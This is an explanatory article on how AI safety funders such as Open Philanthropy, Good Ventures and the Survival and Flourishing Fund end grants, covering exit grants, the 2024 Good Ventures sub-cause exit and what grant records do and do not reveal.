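# How AI safety funders end their support for organizations and projects

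## What does it mean to wind down support, and who funds AI safety?

In October 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of about $1.9 million to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on existential risks from AI. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes the award as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations.

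AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the nonprofits that do this work depend on grants from a few philanthropic funders. A funder winds down support when it lets a grant run out, makes a payment it says is final, cuts its support in steps, hands its grantees to another grantmaker, or closes altogether.

### The vocabulary of endings

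Three grants that CAIS received in 2023 illustrate the main types. A *project grant* pays for a specific piece of work, usually with an end date. In February, CAIS received a project grant of $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). *General support*, also called unrestricted or core funding, is money an organization may spend on any part of its charitable work. CAIS received $4,025,729 of it in April, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023). An *exit grant* is one that the funder announces as its last, meant to give the organization time to find other money, shrink or close. Many foundations call it a tie-off grant. The October grant to CAIS was both an exit grant and general support, since the first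 term describes what happens after the grant and the second describes what the money may pay for.

The remaining terms are easier to understand through a hypothetical research group that spends $100,000 a month and has a two-year grant ending on 30 June.

- *Renewal*: the funder makes a new grant that starts on 1 July.
- *Lapse*: 30 June passes and the funder pays nothing more.
- *Taper*: the funder pays $1.2 million in the next year, $600,000 in the year after, and then nothing.
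- *Notice* is the time between learning that support will end and the last payment running out. If the group hears on 31 January that it will get no renewal, it has five months.
- *Runway* is the number of months the group can keep operating on the money it has and expects. With $600,000 in the bank and $300,000 on its way from another donor, it has nine.

A group with several donors can have much more runway than notice, so it may hear of a lapse very late and still have a year to adjust. A group with one donor has little runway beyond its notice. A *clawback* is harsher than any of these endings because it is a legal demand that a recipient return money already in its account.

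### Four things that can end

"The funding ended" can refer to quite different events. Sometimes only a project ends. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy gave CAIS a grant for prizes at a 2022 conference, a project with a natural end. Two months later, it gave CAIS nearly three times as much to support the organization as a whole.

An organization can continue after a funder stops supporting it. Two years after its exit grant, CAIS was still raising money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $289,000 of general support for CAIS.

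A funder can also close a whole programme and keep operating. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, decided in 2026 to close its Emerging Challenges Fund. When a fund closes, its grantees lose a source of money even if their work is going well.

Finally, the organization itself can close, though its projects may survive. Many AI safety projects are not legal entities and receive their money through a host charity. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, had its 2025 recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund routed through a charity called Ashgro. The money for another project, the Eisenstat Research Program, was to be split equally between Ashgro and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a host shuts down, its projects can look for another host.

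### The main funders and how each decides

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, which Good Ventures or another legal entity then pays. The separation is partly formal, since Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its funding for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million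 in 2025, when it was spread over more than 200 grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. An investigator identifies a possible grantee and consults senior colleagues. The investigation that follows typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. Senior staff then give or refuse conditional approval, often within a week or two. This is effectively the final decision, since over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid once the paying entity completed its legal checks. After payment, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and opens a new investigation as the end date approaches if the grant is eligible for renewal. General support must meet a higher bar than project funding because a whole organization is harder to assess, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance,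 which closed in January 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In each grant round, a panel of outside evaluators, called "Recommenders", scores applications through the "S-Process". Each Recommender specifies how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. Tallinn specifies in the same way how much he values deferring to each Recommender. Software combines these valuations into grant amounts, which Tallinn can then adjust. In 2025, twelve Recommenders took part, and the round produced $34.33 million in recommended funding, nearly all of it general support. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organization raises money from other people.

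Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first need a "Speculation Grant", a quick award that one trusted individual can approve, to be sure of consideration. CAIS received a Speculation Grant of $433,911 in 2025. The full round later settled on $289,000, but the fund does not take back the difference in such cases. Past grantees must submit a new application each time, and the fund warns them that the Recommenders change from round to round and may see things differently. An organization can therefore lose this money without anyone having decided to drop it. Evaluators are also short of time. One of them, writing in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), counted over 200 applications in the 2026 round, for which each evaluator was expected to commit 30 hours. The fund planned to distribute $20–40 million that year.

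Smaller and earlier projects long depended on the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026. It had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. The fund relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives on the kind of work they were funding. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, based on the belief that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of the field. The fund's successor is the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) announces that the new fund will instead have a full-time team, led by Lowe Lundin, and will accept applications at all times and start with about $1 million.

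Lightcone Commons, also new in 2026, is a platform on which several funders make grant decisions alongside each other. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, explained how it works in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators rank projects, and funders either rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two funders with equal budgets would give a project up to $100,000 and $150,000, they split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, for totals of $50,000 and $100,000. Habryka planned a round every three months and expected the first to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. A funder may leave at any time before the final amounts are locked in. After that it has two months to pay, and if it doesn't,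 it may not take part again. Having several funders spreads a grantee's risk somewhat, though Tallinn and Moskovitz are also behind the two largest older funders described here.

### Grant sizes and lengths

Funding terms vary considerably, even within one funder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its 2026 call for founders describes three tiers of funding for new AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's forecasting team offered smaller sums in its call for work on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The funder's grants for training and community-building, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* summarizes for university applicants, are also smaller. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the figures for the new small-grants fund, which is at the bottom of the range.

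| Funder and programme | Typical size | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, first grants in AI governance | $200,000–$2 million a year | 1–2 years |
| Coefficient Giving, new organizations, "pre-seed" | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months |
| Coefficient Giving, new organizations, "seed" | $2–20 million | 18–36 months |
| Coefficient Giving, new or growing organizations, "scale" | $20 million to over $200 million | None stated |
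| Coefficient Giving, AI for forecasting and reasoning | $100,000–$1 million | 6 months–2 years |
| Coefficient Giving, training and community-building | About $300,000 on average | Often several years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | About $16,000–$2.0 million | None stated |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000, rarely over $300,000 | None stated |

The differences in scale between funders matter when a large one leaves. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is larger than the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round. More donors may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A nonprofit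 that loses its main grant before then has few other funders that could replace it in full.

### Why endings are common

Most of the stated grant lengths fall between one and three years. Support continues past a grant's end date only if an investigator reopens the case, senior staff approve it, and a legal entity sends the money.

A funder with 200 active two-year grants has to decide whether to renew about 100 of them each year. Suppose each grant has an 80% chance of renewal. An organization then has about a 51% chance of being renewed three times in a row, or 73% if the renewal rate is 90%. These rates are invented, but any rate below 100% compounds in the same way, so an organization that plans to exist for a decade should expect to lose a funder at some point.

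The time it takes to renew a grant adds to the pressure. Coefficient Giving usually takes two to four months to investigate and approve a grant and pay an American nonprofit, including a median of 22 days for payment, though renewals can be faster. An organization on a one-year grant may therefore have to apply for renewal after eight to ten months of work. Payments to universities take longer, with a median of 50 days in the United States and 76 days elsewhere. A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months. The call for founders eases this pressure by allowing a new organization that is doing well to ask for its next grant after three months.

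End dates are also somewhat flexible. Most Coefficient Giving awards have one, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee whose award has none can keep spending on the same project until the money runs out. A grantee with an end date can ask for a "no-cost extension", which gives it more time but no more money, so the grant lapses later but isn't renewed.

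Outsiders see only some of these endings. Coefficient Giving publishes basic information about its grants by default, so an exit grant normally appears in its public records. A lapse involves no new grant, so there is nothing to publish.

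## Why do AI safety funders stop funding an organization?

Funders often don't publish their reasons for ending support, even when the exit itself is public. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes $2.59 million of this as support for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 as an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. Another donor could learn from this that Open Philanthropy was ending its support for part of Lightcone's work, but would have to guess why.

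The guess matters because some reasons for leaving say a lot about a grantee's quality and others say nothing.

### What each reason implies about the grantee

Funders sometimes stop supporting a project because the work is finished, as with the Center for AI Safety's conference prizes. This is not a reason for donors to think less of the grantee.

A funder may also stop because it judges the work weak. This reason is the most informative to other donors, but "weak" usually means below the funder's bar, which can be very high. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has given figures for its work on innovation policy. In the units the funder uses to compare grants in that area, general funding for scientific research scored about 70 and the bar was about 2,100, so funding that did a lot of good still fell short by a factor of 30. AI safety has no such agreed unit, so the judgment depends more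 on the investigator's own view of which research is promising. It also matters whether the investigator doubted the team or the research direction, because a capable team whose direction failed may deserve money for its next idea, and a promising direction may need a different team.

Funders sometimes drop an organization because they have less money to give. For example, a fund with $10 million might support the best 20 of its 40 applicants at $500,000 each. If its budget falls to $6 million, the grantees ranked 13th to 20th lose their support even if their work is as good as it was the year before. An outsider can infer that they ranked below the grantees the fund kept, which is a mild negative signal. If the fund closes, an outsider can't infer even that, because every grantee loses its funding.

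A funder may also step back because another one is better placed to provide support. A policy institute outside the United States, for instance, may have more credibility at home if its money is local. A grantmaker may also hand a whole programme, such as support for university groups, to a specialist. A grantmaker can still endorse an organization that doesn't receive money from the grantmaker's main donor. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* reports that Coefficient Giving evaluated and endorsed Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, and recommends it to donors in its network.

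Finally, a funder may stop because its priorities change or because it is less willing to bear the burdens that come with a grant. In principle these reasons concern only the funder, but in practice they mix with judgments about the grant itself. A donor who is tired of defending an area will probably judge a mediocre grant within it less generously. The Good Ventures exit of 2024, the best-documented case in AI safety, shows how hard it can be to separate these reasons.

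### The Good Ventures exit of June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", narrower lines of work within the fields it supported. Together they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy, but it would no longer expand into new causes by default.

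Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023. Five percent of that is just under $29 million a year across all causes, including global health, farm animal welfare and AI. Money that is a small share of a funder's budget can still make up most of a grantee's budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures was leaving two areas, farmed invertebrates and wild animals, that had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months.

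Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before it told the public. It apologized for any harm to them and wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It said it had grown too fast and had not properly planned for the time and energy each new cause and sub-cause would take from its leaders. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

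These statements are consistent only if "value" refers to the grantees and "bought in" refers to the areas. A funder that leaves a whole sub-cause drops its best and worst groups alike, so the exit can't show which groups the funder thinks are better. The exit may still reflect doubt about the sub-cause. A donor who shares that doubt has a reason not to fund these groups either, but other donors will find some of them underfunded.

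In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June, Berger (2024) shared the news and added his own apology for the "negative surprise" to grantees and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He warned that his staff would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited time, and he called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk.

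Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. Berger later added that Good Ventures had not deferred to the staff on the costs and benefits in this case. An organization usually learns where it stands from the investigator who handles its grant, but here grantees could lose funding even if their investigator was happy with them.

### Which AI work lost support

In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, Tremlett (2024) noted five months later that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the sub-causes or organizations involved. Berger confirmed that some were "on the AI side". The rest of the information comes from scattered comments of uneven quality.

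The strongest case is research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In his June post, Berger named it as an area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Most people in the field lost the chance of a future grant rather than an existing one. In answer to Tremlett's question, Rethink Priorities said it thought the shift had cost it significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called its estimate speculative.

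Another area was the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk that grew up around LessWrong. The main source here is Lightcone. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's statement that Good Ventures would not accept future recommendations to fund it. Lightcone added that, as far as it knew, most Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. If that is right, this exclusion was broader than the announcement implied. Good Ventures had described exits from subjects, but Lightcone works on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding heavily.

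Right-of-centre AI policy is the most contested. Under Tremlett's question, a commenter reposted a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. Someone replied, "This is false." Habryka then answered that people at and close to Open Philanthropy seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything "right-coded" by the standards of American politics. Other commenters pointed to three grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's centre for criminal justice reform. These grants rule out a general, long-standing refusal to fund the right, but they are poor evidence about AI policy after June 2024, since none was for AI work and one was three years old. A commenter who had a language model search the list of 2024 grants found no right-leaning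 American recipient, but the list covered only a few months, which is too little to settle the question.

In a comment in October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was "now open to considering a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work, which suggests that it had previously limited its support for such work but not ruled it out completely. The same comment is the source for limits on macrostrategy, which is research on large-scale questions about humanity's long-term future.

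### The dispute over motive

In a podcast interview, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025), Habryka rejects the idea that Good Ventures was simply short of time. He says Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so even a good project could be funded only if its reputational risk was *obviously* low.

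This argument is stronger than a complaint about a donor's vanity, because it holds even if Moskovitz was right about every drawback. Suppose Good Ventures would object to 5 grants out of 100, but the staff can't tell which 5 and can't easily ask. They may avoid all 20 that look similar, four times as many as Good Ventures would object to. Applicants who hear about this will drop the same topics before they apply, or keep quiet about their interest in them. Nobody can count the applications that were never made. Critics of the exit call this a chilling effect.

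Habryka's view of the scale has some support. He called the shift huge and predicted that Open Philanthropy's own staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger replied that he certainly agreed with "non-trivial" and that "huge" was a judgement call. The evidence on motive is weaker. Habryka had lost funding in the exit, and his objections to Open Philanthropy go well beyond Good Ventures' restrictions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in reply and sent a written response.

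Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments under Berger's post. The forum now shows those comments as anonymous because he has since deleted his account, but a participant in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected several under his name. Moskovitz objected that talk of reputational risk "narrows the mind too much". He said every grant also caused stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer for him than money. He also said he couldn't know all the grantees or separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise".

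His case is reasonable. A donor is partly responsible for what he funds, and nobody can personally check hundreds of grants a year. The usual solution is to delegate, which works as long as the donor can accept the results. If he often can't, he has to check more grants himself or fund less. Passing the money through another grantmaker may not help much, since critics can trace it back to him. More donors would help because they would share the cost of the grants and the work of choosing and defending them.

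One participant in the *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thread thought Moskovitz felt morally responsible for keeping his money away from harmful work and did not trust Open Philanthropy to make that judgment for him. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the Effective Altruism Forum page for the same episode, thought the main motive was moral objection to some views in the rationality community, but admitted to knowing very little of the background.

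The two sides disagree less than the tone of the argument suggests. The participant who defended Moskovitz accepted that reputation played a part, and Moskovitz himself counted political influence among the things he was short of. They still disagree about how large a part reputation played. The pattern of exits can't settle this, because work that embarrasses a donor also takes up his attention, so concern for reputation and limited attention would each lead him to drop much the same work.

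Why Good Ventures left would still matter to a grantee deciding what to do. If the problem was attention, a co-funder who took on explaining the work might bring Good Ventures back. If it was reputation, the organization might have to change its speakers, associates or topics, and some organizations would rather close. Either way, the exit is weak evidence of how good the organization was.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

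On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the announcement, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. For the time being, it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some smaller areas such as macrostrategy. He did not mention the rationality community. He did not think the change was huge, because his organization was by then working with more donors and could direct money to good projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had already described a major change of direction as Good Ventures neared its intended level of spending.

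The reversal fits the view that the exit was not a judgment of the work. It is harder to explain if a shortage of attention was the only reason for the exit, because judging grants case by case is about the most time-consuming way to run a programme, at least if Good Ventures' own leaders do the judging. They may have had more time by late 2025, or other donors may have made these areas less of a burden.

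A funder's reversal can easily come too late for a grantee. A group with a year of money left in June 2024 would have had to find another donor or close by June 2025. If it had applied on the day of Berger's comment, a new grant, which usually takes two to four months, would have arrived between December 2025 and February 2026, roughly six to eight months after its money ran out. That estimate is optimistic for work on digital minds, because Berger's team was still deciding where such work belonged and whether to invite applications.

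Reopening an area makes organizations eligible for funding again, but it doesn't bring back researchers who have taken other jobs. The donors who filled the gap may also leave, assuming the largest funder will now pay. Founders also learn that an unusual subject can lose its main source of money and regain it within a year and a half, for reasons they can't influence, so some will choose a subject with more secure funding.

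Most of this damage comes from the exit, and refusing to reverse a mistaken exit would be worse. But a funder that thinks it might return could prevent much of the damage by announcing a pause and paying for a small core of staff in the meantime. Good Ventures may not have known in 2024 that it would change its mind, but it did say it was leaving because of its own limits, and such limits can ease.

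### Whether funders should give their reasons

When a large funder leaves, other donors want to know whether it found something wrong. A simple example shows how much they can learn from the funder's explanation. Suppose a funder supports 100 organizations, 70 of them strong and 30 weak. One year it drops 10 because its priorities have changed, and 7 of these are strong and 3 weak, the same proportions as in the whole group. It drops another 12 because it correctly judges them to be weak. An outside donor can't observe the organizations' quality and sees only which ones were dropped and whatever the funder says about them.

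| What the funder does | What the donor hears | Exits | Strong organizations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains nothing | Nothing | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| Explains every priority change truthfully | "Our priorities changed" | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| | Nothing | 12 | 0 |
| Gives the same explanation to 6 weak organizations, out of kindness | "Our priorities changed" | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| | Nothing | 6 | 0 |

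If funders don't explain why they ended a grant, donors will reasonably suspect a problem, and a strong organization will look worse than it is. A truthful explanation returns it to its original 70%. If funders politely give the same explanation for weak organizations when it isn't true, this helps some of them but hurts strong ones, because donors learn to discount the explanation.

Good Ventures' statement that its exit did not reflect the value of the grantees' work should count for more than the usual courtesy, because it covered whole sub-causes. But without a list of the affected organizations, an outside donor couldn't check whether a particular one was among them, so the organization had to make the case itself. When Lightcone asked the public for money that November, Habryka (2024) wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that most of its past funders could no longer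 fund it or expected to give less, "for reasons mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". That may well be true, but the claim came from the person asking for donations, and a statement from Good Ventures naming Lightcone would have been stronger evidence.

A funder's negative judgment of a group's work is a harder problem. A research group that learns its funder has lost faith in its approach can change the approach or stop. If it hears only that the funder "won't be renewing", it may spend its remaining months pitching the same plan to other funders. An honest opinion could also help its staff plan their careers.

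An honest opinion rarely stays private in a field this small, and the largest funder's opinion carries a lot of weight. Even a careful investigation can reach the wrong view, and if other donors adopt that view without checking it, the group loses all its grants over a mistake that should have lost it only one. Funders also have their own reasons to say little. Moskovitz, quoted under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, said he was withholding details of specific decisions because any extra information gave critics more to attack.

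A sensible compromise is to give the grantee the full verdict in private and to publish a reason only when it reflects well on the grantee or is unrelated to it. Good Ventures could have published its list of sub-causes on this principle, though it would have faced arguments about where it had drawn the lines. The second case in the table shows the flaw in this compromise. Once a funder reliably explains the exits that aren't the grantee's fault, everyone can infer that an unexplained exit reflects badly on the grantee. The funder can protect the organizations it thinks are weak only by also staying silent about some of the strong ones, which then have to raise money under undeserved suspicion.

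## What exit grants have AI safety funders made?

Public grant records list at least five exit grants in AI safety and in field-building (training and recruiting people to work on AI and other catastrophic risks). Open Philanthropy recommended all five between 2023 and 2025, for a total of about $4.2 million.

| Recipient | Award date | Exit grant | Stated duration | Previous support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
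| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | About one year | April 2023, $4,025,729 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, work other than LessWrong | 2023 | $370,000 | Part of a two-year award | September 2022 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | None | June 2023 |
| FABRIC | November 2024 | $582,000 | About one year | February 2024 |
| Non-Trivial | April 2025 | $916,374 | Two years | October 2023 |

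FABRIC is a Czech organization that runs camps for talented young people. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) describes Non-Trivial's work as an online fellowship and scholarships for young people interested in high-impact research careers. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024) describes the award to the foundation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, as support for policy research and advocacy on AI safety.

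An exit grant doesn't always end a funder's whole relationship with an organization. Open Philanthropy, for example, kept supporting LessWrong when it stopped funding the rest of Lightcone's work. The exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation covered only its AI safety work. A think tank that works on several subjects can close one programme and continue the others, whereas CAIS and FABRIC were losing general support for the whole organization.

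The term "exit grant" suits a funder like Open Philanthropy, whose investigators follow a grantee over several years and can tell it in advance that they don't expect to renew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels change, so they can't say with much authority that a grant will be the last. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were probably too small to need a formal ending.

### How much time the money bought

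The amount of an exit grant means little until one compares it with what the recipient had been getting. FABRIC is the simplest case. Its earlier awards from Open Philanthropy include $1,436,000 over two years for general support. The comparison with the exit grant, which was meant to last about a year, is:

- Earlier rate: $1,436,000 ÷ 2 = $718,000 a year
- Exit grant as a share of that rate: $582,000 ÷ $718,000 = 81%

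By this measure, FABRIC got a final year of funding at about four-fifths of its former level. However, Open Philanthropy also gave it $500,000 over two years for free camps. If the two grants covered the same years, FABRIC had been receiving $968,000 a year, and the exit grant was only 60% of that. The exit grant's record lists support in February 2024 without an amount, and that support could be either of these grants or another one.

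The CAIS grant is harder to interpret because it came only six months after a much larger one. Good Ventures describes it as "approximately one year of operational support", which could mean two different things.

One assumption is that the exit grant would have covered all of CAIS's costs for a year, which means CAIS was spending about $156,000 a month. At that rate, it would have used less than $1 million of the April grant by October, leaving about $3.1 million. That money and the exit grant together could have funded CAIS for another 32 months.

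If CAIS had planned to spend the April grant within a year, or about $335,000 a month, half of it would have been left in October. That half and the exit grant together would have lasted just under 12 months, which also fits the description. The exit grant alone would have lasted less than six months.

Both calculations leave out other donors and the February 2023 project grant, but they show that the same public record is consistent with either one year of runway or nearly three. The annual spending reported in CAIS's tax returns would narrow the range. Spending near $1.9 million a year would favour the first reading, and spending near $4 million would favour the second.

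Exit grants in other fields don't suggest a standard formula either. Future of Research, a group working to improve how science is organized, received an exit grant of $150,000, equal to one year of its previous funding ($300,000 over two years), according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant*. Good Ventures' *WaitList Zero — General Support (January 2018)* (2018) describes a $100,000 grant meant to last about 18 months while the organization found other funding. Open Philanthropy gave Crate Free USA, an animal welfare group, $69,900 over two years.

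None of the five AI and field-building records mentions a policy on who should receive an exit grant or how large it should be. If Coefficient Giving has a rule, a grantee can't work it out from these cases. A grantee that assumes it will get an exit grant is therefore taking a risk. It also can't predict whether a grant would cover one year or two, which makes a large difference when deciding whether to look for new donors or start closing.

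### Why the records don't explain the exits

None of the five records includes a reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy has explained at least two other exits, and neither explanation reflected badly on the grantee. On its page about Future of Research, it said that it had spent less time on science policy than it expected and didn't feel able to evaluate the group's work properly. The grantee's staff reviewed that page before publication. Open Philanthropy said it made a $100,000 exit grant to Precision Development, an agricultural charity, because the charity evaluator GiveWell had stopped using the "standout charity" label that Precision Development held.

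The timing of an exit grant does not establish why the funder ended its support. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, received its exit grant in July 2024, a month after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some sub-causes. The two events may be connected, as critics were accusing Open Philanthropy of avoiding right-of-centre AI policy. But given how long approval usually took, Open Philanthropy's staff may have started on this grant before the announcement. They may also have decided that the work fell below their funding bar. The record is consistent with any of these possibilities.

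Coincidences of timing are also common for a funder that makes hundreds of grants. Open Philanthropy's *Desegregate CT — Exit Grant* (2023) records an exit grant to a Connecticut housing group in October 2023, the same month as the CAIS exit grant. The shared timing is weak evidence that the two groups lost their support for the same reason.

The award date doesn't show how much notice the grantee had, either. An organization told in April that it would receive a final one-year grant in October would have about 18 months to prepare, while one told on the day of the award would have 12, but their database entries would look the same. The five records also don't list conditions, such as whether the grantee had to present a plan for closing or whether it could apply again.

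### The endings that don't appear

The main public source is Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which at one point in 2025 held 2,289 grants across all causes. It has columns for each grant's title, organization, topic, date and amount, but not for its duration, the reason it was made or whether it was the last to that organization.

Good Ventures doesn't always identify exit grants in their titles. It lists the FABRIC grant as "General Support (2024)" and identifies it as an exit only in the text of the grant's page. A search of titles for "exit grant" would find the grants to the Foundation for American Innovation and Non-Trivial but miss those to FABRIC and Lightcone. Anyone making a complete list would have to open every record.

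Some records also seem to come out late. In a list published by Open Philanthropy, the October 2023 exit grant to CAIS comes after grants from July 2024. If the list is in order of publication, Open Philanthropy published the CAIS grant at least nine months after awarding it. The most recent grant in the table above dates from April 2025, but later exit grants may be missing because of similar delays, or because Good Ventures' database doesn't necessarily include grants funded by Coefficient Giving's other donors.

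A much bigger gap is that the records don't show how many organizations lost support without an exit grant. Five exit grants would cover half of the organizations that Open Philanthropy stopped supporting in this field if there were ten, but only one in twenty if there were a hundred. It is therefore unclear from the records whether an exit grant is the normal way for support to end or an exception.

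A researcher could look for lapses indirectly by taking each organization's latest grant, using the duration, where the text gives one, to work out when the money should have run out, and checking whether another grant followed. This would produce a list of possible lapses. Some projects on it would have finished as planned, and others would have a no-cost extension, a new name, a new host charity or a renewal that the funder hadn't yet published.

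A list of grants can make it look as if a funder has exited when it may not have. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, received $1 million of general support in 2018, which Open Philanthropy describes as a two-year renewal, and then $375,000 in 2020. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CFAR shows no general support after that, but it does include $700,000 in 2022 for SPARC, a CFAR summer programme. An outsider can't tell from the titles and amounts alone whether the funder had left and come back or had only stopped funding the organization as a whole.

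Because of this gap, judging AI safety funders by their exit grants would probably make their typical exit look more generous than it is. Organizations that got exit grants received at least some money after the funder decided to leave, while those whose grants lapsed received none and may also have had less warning.

### What became of the recipients

The grant records end with the exit grants, so evidence of what happened to the recipients afterward has to come from other sources. CAIS was still raising money in 2025, and Lightcone was running new projects in 2026. Non-Trivial's two-year grant should last until about April 2027, so it hasn't yet had to manage without Open Philanthropy's money. FABRIC's final year would have ended around November 2025. The records don't show whether another donor took over funding FABRIC or the Foundation for American Innovation.

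Tax returns can't yet fully show what happened in 2026, because an American charity whose accounts follow the calendar year will report its 2026 spending in 2027, often late in the year. An organization's size matters here as much as its survival, since it could keep its name and website but lose three-quarters of its staff.

Even if all five recipients turn out to be in good health, it would be a mistake to credit the exit grants, because the recipients might have survived without them. If CAIS's exit grant covered one year, for example, the money ran out around October 2024. CAIS must then have had other money, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation was less than a sixth of the exit grant and came too late to cover the months in between. With that other money, CAIS might have survived the loss of its largest funder anyway. If the exit grant and the April grant together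 covered nearly three years, they could have supported CAIS for most of the time since on their own. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing CAIS's accounts.

The comparison is harder because funders choose which organizations get exit grants. Suppose a funder stops supporting 20 organizations and gives exit grants to the 10 with the best prospects. Two years later, 8 of those 10 are still operating, compared with 4 of the other 10. The grants appear to have saved four organizations, but the whole difference could be because the funder picked stronger ones. If it had instead picked the organizations that depended on it most, more of them might have closed than in the other group, even if the grants helped.

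Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding was also growing unusually fast in this period. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. A group it had dropped would get none of this directly, but might still benefit if other donors saw Coefficient Giving paying for most of the field and turned to the groups it had left out. The group might also lose its best staff to richer organizations. Either effect could easily matter more than a single year of exit funding.

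Timing would give better evidence of whether an exit grant kept an organization open. Say an organization has six months of reserves when it hears that its funder is leaving, and finds a new donor ten months later. Without an exit grant, it would have run out of money four months before the new donor arrived, so there is a good case that the grant kept it open. If the new donor arrived after three months, the grant may have helped, but the organization probably would have survived without it. To make this comparison, a funder would need to record when it told the grantee it was leaving, how much the grantee had in reserve and when replacement money arrived.

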